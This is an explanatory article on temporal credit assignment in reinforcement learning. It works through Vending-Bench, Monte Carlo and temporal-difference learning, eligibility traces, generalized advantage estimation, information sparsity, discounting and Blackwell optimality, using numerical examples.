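# Temporal credit assignment between AI actions and distant consequences

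## The problem of crediting early actions for late results

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a learning system's earlier actions produced a later result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Unless the system can trace a good result back to the action that produced it, it will repeat whatever else it did along the way. The problem comes up constantly in long-running work and hardly at all in short games with quick scores.

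Running a vending machine is a small example of such work. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a simulation, built by the company Andon Labs, in which a language model does this. The model researches products with a search engine and orders stock from wholesalers by email. For physical jobs, it instructs a second AI program to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash. A run starts with $500, costs $2 a day in fees and takes about 2,000 interactions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The research group Epoch AI's results page, *Vending-Bench 2*, describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Some suppliers are adversarial, some deliveries come late or never, and customers demand refunds. The main score is the money left at the end of the year.

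If a Vending-Bench run ends with a high balance, the cause might be a wholesaler the model picked in the first week, a price rise in June, or a good summer for cold drinks. The final balance doesn't show which. The model can check its balance during the year, which helps a little, but each day's balance already combines the effects of many earlier choices. Nobody has to separate those effects to use Vending-Bench as a test, but a developer who wanted to train a model on the year's profit would. More recent tests add further delay. *AutoVend* (2026), which covers a network of machines where every restock needs a paid site visit, lists one simulation with feedback at mixed speeds and another in which sales revenue settles late.

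### Minsky's question and Sutton's name for it

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the problem its lasting formulation in 1961. A chess program clearly wins or loses, but it makes a vast number of internal decisions along the way, and Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a win among them. He thought the obvious method, giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, worked only where the decisions contributed more or less independently, and that machines built that way were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

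Minsky's cautionary example was an experiment by Richard Friedberg, whose machine was meant to write very simple computer programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and recorded success or failure. Each success made the individual instructions more likely to appear in the same positions later. The machine learned some trivial tasks, but it took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because instructions work in groups and rewarding each one separately misses what made the program work.

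The computer scientist Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), later gave the problem the name that researchers still use. Cichosz, in *Truncating Temporal Differences*, takes the term from the thesis and defines it as assigning credit or blame for a system's overall outcomes to each of its individual actions, which may lie several steps back. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect six more recent definitions, which differ in wording, and find that they all converge on the question Minsky asked. The word "temporal" distinguishes the problem from the related problems of dividing credit among several agents and among the parameters of a neural network.

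### A late result and a crowded one

The vending business is hard to learn from because the result comes late and because many actions come before it. These two difficulties are easy to confuse.

Delayed results and credit shared among many actions can each occur without the other. In Friedberg's machine, the result of each program was available as soon as it ran, but 64 instructions shared the credit for every success. If a forester plants oak on one plot and pine on an identical one, then leaves both alone for thirty years, the result comes late, but the choice of species is the only decision to credit.

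The long wait and the large number of interactions also need different remedies. A fast simulation removes most of the wait. One run of the original Vending-Bench takes five to ten hours of real time, according to The Decoder. But speeding up the simulation doesn't reduce the 2,000 interactions between the first email and the final balance. In a real shop, the developer would face both problems.

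Experimenters can also hold the delay fixed and change what happens during it. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) does this with a simulated game called Key-to-Door, in which the agent must fetch a key, then collects apples for reward, and finally needs the key to get through a door. The paper compares a version with a fixed number of apples in every round against one where the number varies around the same average. In the fixed version, large apple rewards somewhat slowed the agent in learning to fetch the key while it was still learning to gather apples. They slowed it far more when the number varied. So a good part of the difficulty attributed to delay comes from unrelated rewards received during the delay.

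### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning has a small standard vocabulary, which Pignatelli and colleagues set out formally. The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions. At each step it faces a *state*, the current situation, which in the vending case is the stock, the cash and the unread mail. Often the agent sees only part of the state and has to rely on the history of what it has seen. It then takes an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, in modern systems a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. After an action the environment may return a *reward*, which is a number. An *episode* is one stretch of interaction from start to end, and a *trajectory* is the record of its states, actions and rewards.

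The *return* adds up the rewards from a given step t to the last step, T:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay. When γ equals 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return from the start of the episode.

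Any single return is partly luck, so the theory works with expectations. The *value* of a state, written V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its current policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that an action does better than the policy's average choice in the same state. Advantage compares an action with its alternatives, regardless of how good the situation is. If a shop has only two possible suppliers and would lose $10 with the first and $20 with the second, choosing the first has a positive advantage under any policy that sometimes chooses the second. The older "advantage updating" method that Cichosz describes instead gives the best action a score of 0 and every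 worse action a negative score. Advantage is the measure of credit that matters most for training in practice, though researchers have proposed several alternatives.

### From advantage to learning

A policy gradient method uses advantages to change an agent's behaviour. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a large language model has billions of them. After the agent takes an action, the method computes the gradient, a list of how sensitive the logarithm of that action's probability is to a small change in each parameter. It multiplies the gradient by an estimate of the action's advantage and adds a small fraction of the result to the parameters. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in similar states, and a negative one makes it less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions in a state must sum to 1, raising the probability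 of one action lowers the combined probability of the others.

Rewarding an action for beating expectations is an old idea. Cichosz describes AHC, an algorithm from Sutton's thesis that raises an action's "merit" when its long-term consequences look better than the agent predicted and lowers it when they look worse.

The method doesn't have the true advantage, so it uses an estimate. A common one is the return that followed the action minus the value the agent had predicted for the state where it took the action. This credits the action with everything that came after it, including events it didn't affect. The effects of those unrelated events tend to cancel out over many episodes, but not within a single one.

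### How developers train language models

This problem does not arise during most of a language model's training. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The text supplies the right answer immediately, so each prediction gets its own correction, and no later result has to be divided among earlier predictions.

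Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, usually following a round of training on example answers. The model is the agent, the text so far is the state, and the action is either the next token or the next whole message. The rewards may come from human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. In mathematics and programming, software can often replace human judges by comparing an answer with the known solution or running the code against tests. Developers also train models on agent tasks, in which the model searches, edits files and runs programs over many steps before a final check determines whether the job succeeded.

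In all of these settings, developers usually use an *outcome reward*, a single number for the finished result. This is tolerable for a short reply. But in an agent task with several hundred actions, the developer has only that number for judging all of them, which is the same problem as with Minsky's chess program.

### A shop with two suppliers

A much simpler shop than the vending business makes the arithmetic manageable. At step 0 an AI assistant advises the shopkeeper which of two suppliers to use, and the shopkeeper follows the advice. The good supplier adds 1 to the shop's total profit; the bad one adds 0. Then T more steps go by. Each adds some profit that has nothing to do with the supplier, from the weather, say, or a broken fridge. These amounts are independent of the advice and of one another, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Nobody sees them separately. The assistant's reward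 is the total at the end, without discounting:

total profit = (1 or 0) + e(1) + e(2) + … + e(T)

where e(1) is the unrelated profit at step 1, and so on.

Reinforcement learning researchers already use a task similar to the shop example. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a small diagnostic task in which only the first decision matters and the experimenter can lengthen the chain of steps after it. The chain has at most 100 steps, according to *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), and along it the agent receives random rewards that no action can influence. The shop is harder in one respect, because its random amounts are mixed into the total.

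The set-up is kept simple so that there are few other explanations if learning goes badly. Osband and colleagues name three challenges for an efficient agent: generalising from its data, exploring well, and weighing long-term consequences. The shop has a single situation, so there is nothing to generalise to, and with only two options, an assistant that starts out undecided will try both often enough. It also doesn't need to remember its advice, because it has no later decisions to make. A real assistant would keep making decisions during those T steps, and the effects of those decisions would be one more source of unrelated profit for anyone judging the first piece of advice.

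Suppose the assistant starts by recommending each supplier half the time. The action values are 1 for the good supplier and 0 for the bad one, and the value of the opening state is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. A single parameter θ, starting at 0, controls the policy, and the probability of recommending the good supplier is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The step size is 1, which is large but keeps the numbers readable. With the true advantages, one policy gradient update raises θ by 0.25 whichever supplier the assistant recommended, because making the good choice more likely and making the bad one less likely both increase θ. The probability of good advice rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

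However, training uses only the total profit. Suppose the assistant recommends the good supplier and the unrelated profits sum to −2.3. The shop finishes at −1.3, which is 1.8 below the expected 0.5. The update therefore lowers θ by 0.9, and the probability of recommending the good supplier drops to 0.29, even though the advice was right. With T = 10 and bell-shaped random profits, the unrelated profits sum to −2.3 or lower in nearly one episode in four.

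## Why delay makes learning slow

The way the shop's assistant estimates values partly determines how many episodes it needs before the luck averages out, and how fast that number grows with the delay. Monte Carlo learning waits for the end of the episode and learns from the whole return. Temporal-difference learning updates after every step, using its own estimate of the rewards still to come. Longer delays make Monte Carlo estimates noisier and keep temporal-difference estimates wrong for longer.

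### Two update rules

Both methods keep an estimate V(s) of each state's value and move it a little towards a target. Szepesvári (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for MDPs*, gives the rules in essentially this form, where s is the state at step t, s′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, a small positive number:

Monte Carlo: V(s) ← V(s) + α·[G(t) − V(s)]

Temporal difference: V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r(t) + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

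The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to its target. The Monte Carlo target is G(t), the return that followed. The temporal-difference target is the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another *bootstrapping*. The amount in the second pair of brackets is the temporal-difference error, δ(t).

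Suppose a shopkeeper expects in May to end the year with $4,000. In June a cheap delivery arrives and the forecast rises to $4,600. A Monte Carlo learner would wait until December to update the May estimate, while a temporal-difference learner would raise it in June because the June forecast uses more information.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) set out temporal-difference learning as a general method. Earlier programs, including Arthur Samuel's checkers player, had used the method, but it was poorly understood. Sutton proved that it converges in some special cases, and argued that for most real-world prediction problems it predicts more accurately than conventional methods and needs less memory and less peak computation.

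Szepesvári gives a small example in which bootstrapping helps. Nine episodes in ten start in state 1 and the rest start in state 2. Both states lead to state 3, and leaving state 3 gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. When a Monte Carlo learner updates state 2, its target is the reward from a single episode, which has a variance of 0.25 however long training has lasted. A temporal-difference learner instead uses its estimate for state 3, which also averages rewards from the episodes that began in state 1. This target becomes more accurate as training continues, so the temporal-difference learner learns the value of state 2 faster. If the final reward is always 1, the Monte Carlo learner is faster because its target is correct from the first episode, while the temporal-difference target for state 2 stays wrong until the estimate for state 3 is accurate.

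### Counting trials in the shop

In the supplier example, the assistant can average the total profit over the episodes in which it recommended each supplier. This is the simplest form of Monte Carlo learning. For a given supplier, the total has variance T because the variances of the T random profits add up. The difference between the suppliers stays at 1 however long the delay is.

Statisticians have a standard calculation for how many trials such a comparison takes. If the assistant tries each supplier n times, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2T/n, and the square root of that is its standard error. A test at 5% significance would report a difference between two identical suppliers only one time in twenty. For that, the threshold has to be 1.96 standard errors. A test with 80% power detects a real difference four times in five, which requires the true difference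 to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. So the true difference must equal 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives:

n = 2 × 2.80² × variance ÷ difference² ≈ 15.7 × variance ÷ difference²

That is about 16 trials per supplier with T = 1 and about 1,570 with T = 100. If each trial took five to ten hours, like a run of the original Vending-Bench, running the 3,140 trials for two suppliers one after another would take roughly two to four years.

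The same noise affects a learning algorithm, even though it doesn't run significance tests. Subtracting the predicted value of 0.5, as the policy gradient update does, doesn't reduce the noise, because 0.5 is the same in every episode. The difficulty here comes from the shop's random profits, not from the wait itself. Without them, one trial of each supplier would be enough to compare the suppliers for any T.

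Temporal-difference learning would be useful if the shopkeeper could see the profit of each step separately. If the good supplier's extra 1 also always arrived at step 1, a one-step target would contain only that step's noise. About 16 trials per supplier would then be enough even with T = 100, provided the estimate for the following state was accurate. But in the original example the shopkeeper sees only a single total, so a temporal-difference learner has to average out the same noise in its estimates for the final step before it can pass anything useful back.

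### A ten-step chain

Passing reward information back to earlier states is slow even without noise. For example, an agent might always walk through a chain of ten states in order. Leaving the last state gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. There is no discounting, so the true value of every state is 1. The value estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1.

In the first episode only the last state's estimate changes, to 0.1, because everywhere else the agent compares zero with zero. In the second episode the ninth state's estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 0.1, to 0.01. The effect of the reward travels back one state per episode, so the first state's estimate stays at zero until the tenth episode, when it rises to 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth.

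To see how long the rest takes, write v(k, n) for the estimate, after n episodes, of the state k steps from the reward. The agent updates each state before it updates the next one, so each target is the next state's estimate from the previous episode:

v(k, n) = 0.9·v(k, n−1) + 0.1·v(k−1, n−1)

with v(0, n) = 1 standing for the reward. The same equation describes a biased coin that lands heads 10% of the time, if v(k, n) is the probability of getting at least k heads in n tosses. When the last toss is tails (probability 0.9), the earlier tosses must already contain k heads. When it is heads (probability 0.1), k−1 are enough.

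So the first state's estimate after n episodes equals the probability of at least ten heads in n tosses. Ten heads take 100 tosses on average. The estimate is 0.02 after 50 episodes, passes 0.5 at episode 97, and reaches 0.55 after 100 and 0.94 after 150. For a chain of k states, the estimate reaches 0.5 after about k/α episodes.

A Monte Carlo learner with the same learning rate raises every state's estimate above one half in seven episodes, because each episode moves every estimate a tenth of the way towards 1. The chain contains no randomness, so rerunning the experiment would give the temporal-difference learner exactly the same estimates, all of them too low. Statisticians call this kind of systematic error *bias*.

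### Eligibility traces and the parameter λ

An agent can compromise by bootstrapping after several steps, so that its target is the next few rewards plus the estimate for the state after them. TD(λ) methods blend the targets for every number of steps, giving the n-step target a weight of (1−λ)·λ^(n−1), where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the one-step target counts, and at λ = 1 the method becomes Monte Carlo learning.

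TD(λ) usually uses *eligibility traces* because waiting to collect all those targets would be awkward. Each state has a trace, a number that rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by γλ at every step. Whenever a temporal-difference error occurs, the algorithm updates every state's estimate at once, adding α times the error times the state's trace, so recently visited states receive most of the credit.

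In the ten-step chain with λ = 0.9, the reward at the end of the first episode produces an error of 1. The agent left the first state nine steps earlier, so that state's trace has shrunk to 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With a learning rate of 0.1, the state's estimate rises to 0.039. Without traces, the estimate would stay at zero until the end of episode ten, when it would rise to one ten-billionth.

The same arithmetic limits how far back traces can carry credit. In a chain of 100 states, the first state's trace at the end of the episode would be 0.9⁹⁹, about 0.00003. Setting λ closer to 1 carries credit further back but adds more of the noise found in Monte Carlo learning. Szepesvári reports that practitioners find the best λ by trial and error. He also notes that λ = 1 tends to give very poor estimates with realistic amounts of data, and that lower values converge much faster.

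### Generalized advantage estimation

Policy gradient methods need advantages, and a temporal-difference error is already a rough estimate of one, because it measures whether things look better or worse than expected one step after the action. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine it with the errors that follow, at shrinking weights:

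Â(t) = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

At λ = 1 the value estimates for the intermediate states cancel, leaving the return minus the value the agent predicted at the start. This is the estimate the shop's assistant used. It introduces no bias of its own, even if the predicted values are wrong, but it contains all the noise of the episode. At λ = 0 only the first error remains, which is much less noisy but is biased whenever the value estimates are. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous because more data reduces variance, while a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

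They tested the formula on simulated robots that learned to walk or to stand up, and on the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart. Values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 did badly. For standing up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave about the same result. The two-legged robot learned a stable gait from the equivalent of 5.8 days of walking.

These experiments are weak evidence about long delays because the walking robots received a reward for forward speed at every step, and each step lasted a hundredth of a second. With λ = 0.97, the formula gives little weight to errors more than about 33 steps ahead, or a third of a second.

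In the shop example with λ = 0.97, T = 100 and no discounting, an error at the final step reaches the original advice with a weight of 0.97¹⁰⁰, about 0.05, so the advice gets almost no direct credit for the total. The rest has to come through the value estimates. If these already distinguish the two suppliers, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 1 as soon as the shopkeeper follows good advice, so the first error is +0.5, the true advantage. Schulman and colleagues point out that, in general, a perfect value function turns a delayed effect into an immediate one. But the assistant would have to learn that value function from the same noisy totals, and telling a value of 1 from a value of 0 against a variance of 100 again takes about 1,570 trials per supplier. A value function is most useful where the agent can learn it from something less noisy than the final total, or can reuse what it learned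 in other situations.

### What the exponential results cover

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a method for moving late rewards to earlier steps, makes much stronger claims about delay. It proves one theorem about each way of learning, and both theorems assume a table with a separate entry for every combination of state and action.

One paper's theorem on temporal-difference learning assumes that the only reward comes at the end, all estimates start at zero, and the learning rate α is below 1. The estimate i steps before the last one then receives its first correction no earlier than episode i, and that correction is the reward multiplied by α^(i+1). With eligibility traces, the credit decays as (γλ)^k over k steps. The paper concludes from this that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to remove its bias grows exponentially with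 the number of delay steps.

The ten-step chain fits all those assumptions, and its first state gets a first correction of 0.1¹⁰. Yet that state's estimate passes the halfway mark at episode 97. Later corrections are far larger because by then the states nearer the reward have almost correct estimates to pass back. A tiny first correction therefore doesn't imply an exponential wait. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge this, citing earlier work in which learning time is only "superquadratic" when the learning rate is fixed and the agent always follows the same path. They say their own claim concerns agents that follow random paths. In the chain, the number of episodes grows in proportion to the chain's length, and the number of single updates grows with the square of the length.

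Learning time grows exponentially with the length of the chain only if some other factor is present, and one candidate is a learning rate that shrinks too quickly. If the agent uses a rate of 1/n in episode n, each estimate becomes the plain average of all its past targets, including the useless early zeros. The coin argument still applies, but the coin now lands heads with probability 1/n on toss n. Heads become so rare that each extra state in the chain multiplies the wait by about 2.7. The table gives the number of episodes before the first state's estimate reaches half its true value.

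| States in the chain | Monte Carlo, rate 0.1 | One-step temporal difference, rate 0.1 | One-step temporal difference, rate 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 47 | 57 |
| 10 | 7 | 97 | about 8,700 |
| 20 | 7 | 197 | about 190 million |

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, prove a similar result for Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that estimates action values and bootstraps from the best next action. With a learning rate of 1/t at time t, the learning time can grow exponentially in 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that still matter under the discount. With a rate that falls more slowly, 1/t^ω for some ω between ½ and 1, the learning time grows only polynomially. Developers can avoid this source of exponential growth by choosing the slower-falling rate.

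Slow learning is harder to avoid when paths are random. Suppose each step leads at random to one of two new states and the paths never rejoin. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible endings, and the agent reaches each one about once in 1,024 episodes. Whatever the learning rate, information about each ending has to pass back through states that the agent seldom revisits. The problem shrinks as paths merge more often, because the agent can pool what it learns in a state that many paths share, as in Szepesvári's three-state example.

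The Monte Carlo theorem from Arjona-Medina and colleagues concerns how far noise spreads. It assumes no discounting, states that can occur only at one particular step of the episode, and random links between the states of successive steps. If a single state at step k becomes a source of randomness, the estimates become noisier for every earlier state from which the agent might reach it. If each state has two possible predecessors and no two states share one, the number of noisier estimates after ten steps back is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047. The doubling can't last, because far enough back, nearly every state can lead to the noisy one. With 1,000 states at each step, each extra step of delay would then add only about 1,000 estimates. In a simulated grid world with delays of 5 to 30 steps, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that the number of high-variance estimates did rise exponentially.

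That number is a count of noisy estimates, not a learning time. The supplier calculation gives the number of trials needed to get one estimate right, which rises only in proportion to T. An agent that needs good estimates for just a few states may never have to run the trials needed for the thousands of others. Neither theorem transfers directly to a neural network, because correcting the network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states.

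### Rewards that carry little information

Learning can be slow even when rewards are not *sparse*, meaning zero at almost every step, though researchers often blame sparsity. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) give a counterexample in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. Adding the same positive constant to every reward gives the agent feedback at each step, but learning which actions matter remains as hard as before. They also say that the best policy stays the same. That is true if episodes have a fixed length, but an agent that can end an episode early now has a reason to prolong it. Schulman and colleagues added such a constant to their walking robots' rewards to encourage longer episodes.

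What makes credit assignment hard, on this account, is that actions carry little information about returns. Arumugam and colleagues measure it as follows, with A for the action, Z for the return and S for the state:

I(A; Z | S) = average of D( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) )

Here p(Z | s) is the distribution of returns from state s under the current policy, and p(Z | s, a) is the distribution after the agent takes action a in that state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The average runs over the states and actions that the policy produces. A problem is *ε-information-sparse* if this average is at most a small number ε for every policy the agent might start with.

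One illustration is a large grid with a single rewarded square. An agent that wanders at random almost always ends with a return of zero, whichever way it steps, so it learns almost nothing from its actions. If the reward is instead minus the distance to the goal, nearly every step shifts the distribution of returns, which helps the agent learn. Adding a constant to every reward also makes the reward dense, but it doesn't help the agent learn.

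If the shop's assistant recommends each supplier half the time, the measure is about 0.16 bits per episode at T = 1 and 0.0018 bits at T = 100, compared with the 1 bit needed to identify the supplier with certainty. This roughly hundredfold drop matches the rise from 16 trials to 1,570. Without random profits, each total would carry the full bit after any delay, which is why a Monte Carlo learner can easily learn from a delayed result that is free of noise.

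The measure depends on the problem and the starting policy, but not on the learning algorithm. A one-step temporal-difference learner would still be slow in the noiseless shop, because it must pass the result back through every intermediate state. The measure also counts any change in the distribution of returns. A supplier who made profits more erratic without changing their average would score above zero, although choosing that supplier has no advantage. To compute the measure, an agent must estimate a whole distribution of returns for each action, which takes a lot of data in exactly the problems where the data carry little information. Arumugam and colleagues leave open how to build the measure into a training algorithm.

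Pignatelli and colleagues say the same shortage grows as researchers move towards real-world tasks, where an agent's actions determine less and less of the outcome.

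## Discounting and what it leaves out

A developer who can't average away the noise in late rewards can instead give them less weight with a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward that arrives k steps after an action by γ^k. Discounting often makes learning easier, but it can leave the agent with almost no reason to avoid a harm that comes late enough.

### The effective horizon

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. If an action brings a benefit of 1 now and a harm 1,000 steps later, the harm has to exceed about 23,000 before the agent gains by avoiding the action.

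Researchers often summarise a discount factor by its *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. This is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so an endless stream of equal rewards is worth as much as 100 undiscounted ones. As Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) note in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, some planning programs use this number as the depth at which they stop looking ahead. In a learning agent, however, the weights fade gradually, and rewards beyond the horizon still supply 37% of the stream's value. Delaying a reward by another full horizon divides its weight by about 2.7.

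### Four reasons to discount

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes problems where the discount factor γ describes something real from those where the developer adds it for convenience. A real γ can represent a preference for earlier rewards or a chance that the process ends. An artificial γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends, or makes estimates less noisy. These reasons differ in how well they justify ignoring a distant harm.

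Preferring earlier rewards makes sense for money, which can earn interest. A discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step. If a step is a day, γ = 0.99 implies about 1% a day, or 3,800% a year. An ordinary rate of 5% a year gives a daily γ of about 0.99987 and an effective horizon of 20 years. The preference for earlier money therefore supports only mild discounting, and it is an even weaker argument when the harm falls on other people. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether it is ethical to discount the value of a clean environment. Discounting also rewards an agent for postponing harm. At γ = 0.99, moving a penalty of 100 from step 10 to step 110 reduces its discounted size from 90 to 33.

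γ can be interpreted as the probability that the process continues after each step, in which case the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, describe this as discounting by the probability that the agent survives to collect the reward. That is a good reason to ignore rewards that will never arrive, but some harms arrive whether or not the agent is still running. If the shopkeeper replaces the AI assistant in March, the supplier it recommended can still fail to deliver in June. Dewanto and Gallagher also point out that a constant γ is inaccurate if the agent's own actions affect when the process ends.

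Keeping the total reward finite is a reason to discount only in tasks that never end. In such a task, a policy that earns 1 per step and one that earns 2 both have an infinite total, so we can't tell from the totals which is better. Any discount factor γ below 1 makes both totals finite, so this is no reason to choose 0.99 over 0.999999.

The most practical reason for discounting is that it lowers variance. In the supplier example, if the shopkeeper sees the profit of each of the 100 steps separately, the assistant can compare average discounted returns with γ = 0.9. If the good supplier's extra 1 always arrives at step 1, the comparison takes about 83 trials per supplier instead of 1,570, because discounting removes most of the later noise. If the extra 1 arrives at step 50, discounting shrinks it far more than it shrinks the noise, and the comparison takes about 2.5 million trials. Discounting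 therefore helps a developer who already knows that an action's effects come early, but it makes late effects much harder to find. In the original example, where the shopkeeper sees only a single total at the end, discounting shrinks the difference and the noise equally, so the number of trials stays the same.

### The printer and the mail

Discounting can also make the agent prefer the wrong policy, even with perfect information. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications* (Schneckenreither, 2020) adapts an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two errands. The printer loop takes 5 steps and ends with a reward of 5, while the mail loop takes 10 steps and ends with a reward of 20. (The paper prints the larger reward as 10, but only 20 fits the averages and the threshold it reports.) The mail loop therefore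 averages a reward of 2 per step, compared with 1 for the printer loop.

In ten steps the agent can finish the printer loop twice or the mail loop once. Both patterns then repeat, so whichever is worth more over ten steps is worth more overall. A reward on the fifth step has a weight of γ⁴, and one on the tenth has a weight of γ⁹. The mail loop is better when:

20γ⁹ > 5γ⁴ + 5γ⁹

Subtracting 5γ⁹ from both sides and dividing by 15γ⁴ leaves γ⁵ > 1/3, so γ has to exceed 3^(−1/5), or about 0.8027. Below that value, the agent will keep choosing the printer loop, which gives half as much reward per step. More data won't change its choice, because the printer loop has the higher discounted return.

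Setting γ = 0.99 is safe here only because the loops are short. If the loops took 500 and 1,000 steps for the same two rewards, the threshold would rise to 3^(−1/500), or about 0.9978, and an agent with γ = 0.99 would choose the printer. The threshold is easy to get wrong even for the short loops, and Schneckenreither corrects an earlier paper that put it at 0.75.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

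One way to avoid the threshold is to drop discounting and maximize the *average reward* per step. For a policy that runs forever, this is:

ρ = limit of (expected total reward over N steps) / N, as N grows

The mail loop has the higher average, 2 to 1, and still would if both loops were a hundred times longer. But as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) explain in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, the average ignores whatever the agent collects in any finite period. A harm that recurs forever counts fully, however late it begins, but a single loss of a million doesn't count at all, because it is averaged over infinitely many steps.

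*Blackwell optimality* is stricter. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is the best policy for every γ from some point up to 1. The mathematician David Blackwell showed in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. The reason it handles one-off losses better lies in a formula for the discounted value of a state s:

V(s) = ρ/(1−γ) + h(s) + error

Here h(s), the *bias* of the state (unrelated to the statistical bias of an estimate), is the total by which the rewards after s exceed the average. The error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. When γ is close enough to 1, the first term dominates, so the policy with the highest average reward is best. If two policies have the same average, the one with the higher h(s) is better, and a one-off loss of a million lowers h(s) by a million. A Blackwell-optimal agent would still accept that loss in exchange for any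 permanent increase in the average.

To find such a policy with ordinary discounted methods, the developer needs a γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the lowest value above which every policy optimal under discounting is also Blackwell-optimal. For the printer and the mail, it is 0.8027.

Raising γ towards this value doesn't always improve the agent's choices along the way. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately, or it can choose a reward of 6 one step later followed by a loss of 8 the step after that. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ². At γ = 0.2 that is 0.88, so the agent takes the 1. At γ = 0.3 it is 1.08, so the agent chooses the second option, although it loses 2 overall. At γ = 0.6 the agent takes the 1 again. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the choice worse because it increases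 the discounted gain more than the discounted loss.

The best policy can switch back and forth like this any number of times as γ rises, even when only two policies are available. An agent that behaves well at several discount factors may therefore behave badly at a higher one. The example also includes a third option that ties with the immediate 1 at γ = 0.75 and is worse above that, so 0.75 is the Blackwell discount factor. Some earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, used the term for the point from which a given Blackwell-optimal policy remains optimal. That point is 0.5 here, which is below the tie.

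Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive a formula for a γ that is always high enough. For a problem with two states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it gives a γ about 0.00000004 below 1, or an effective horizon of about 26 million steps. With ten states, the gap shrinks to about 10^(−154), and a computer using standard 64-bit numbers can't distinguish such a γ from 1. The formula covers the worst case, and many problems can use a γ much further from 1.

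### Long tasks with few rewards

Denis studies a simple situation in which the required γ comes very close to 1. The agent can stay where it is and collect a small reward ε at every step, or walk for H steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Staying is worth ε/(1−γ) and walking is worth γ^H/(1−γ), so the agent walks only if γ^H exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01, γ must exceed 0.01^(1/H), which approaches 1 as H grows.

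| Steps to the better place | γ must exceed | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.631 | 3 steps |
| 100 | 0.955 | 22 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 | 218 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.99954 | 2,172 steps |

A developer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate a safe γ. Denis proves that knowing only two of these three values isn't enough, because for any γ the developer picks, there is an environment that matches the known values but in which the agent stays with the small reward forever. If the distance is unknown, for example, it could be too long for whatever γ the developer chose. This is a serious problem for long tasks, since the developer usually wants the agent to learn such facts itself.

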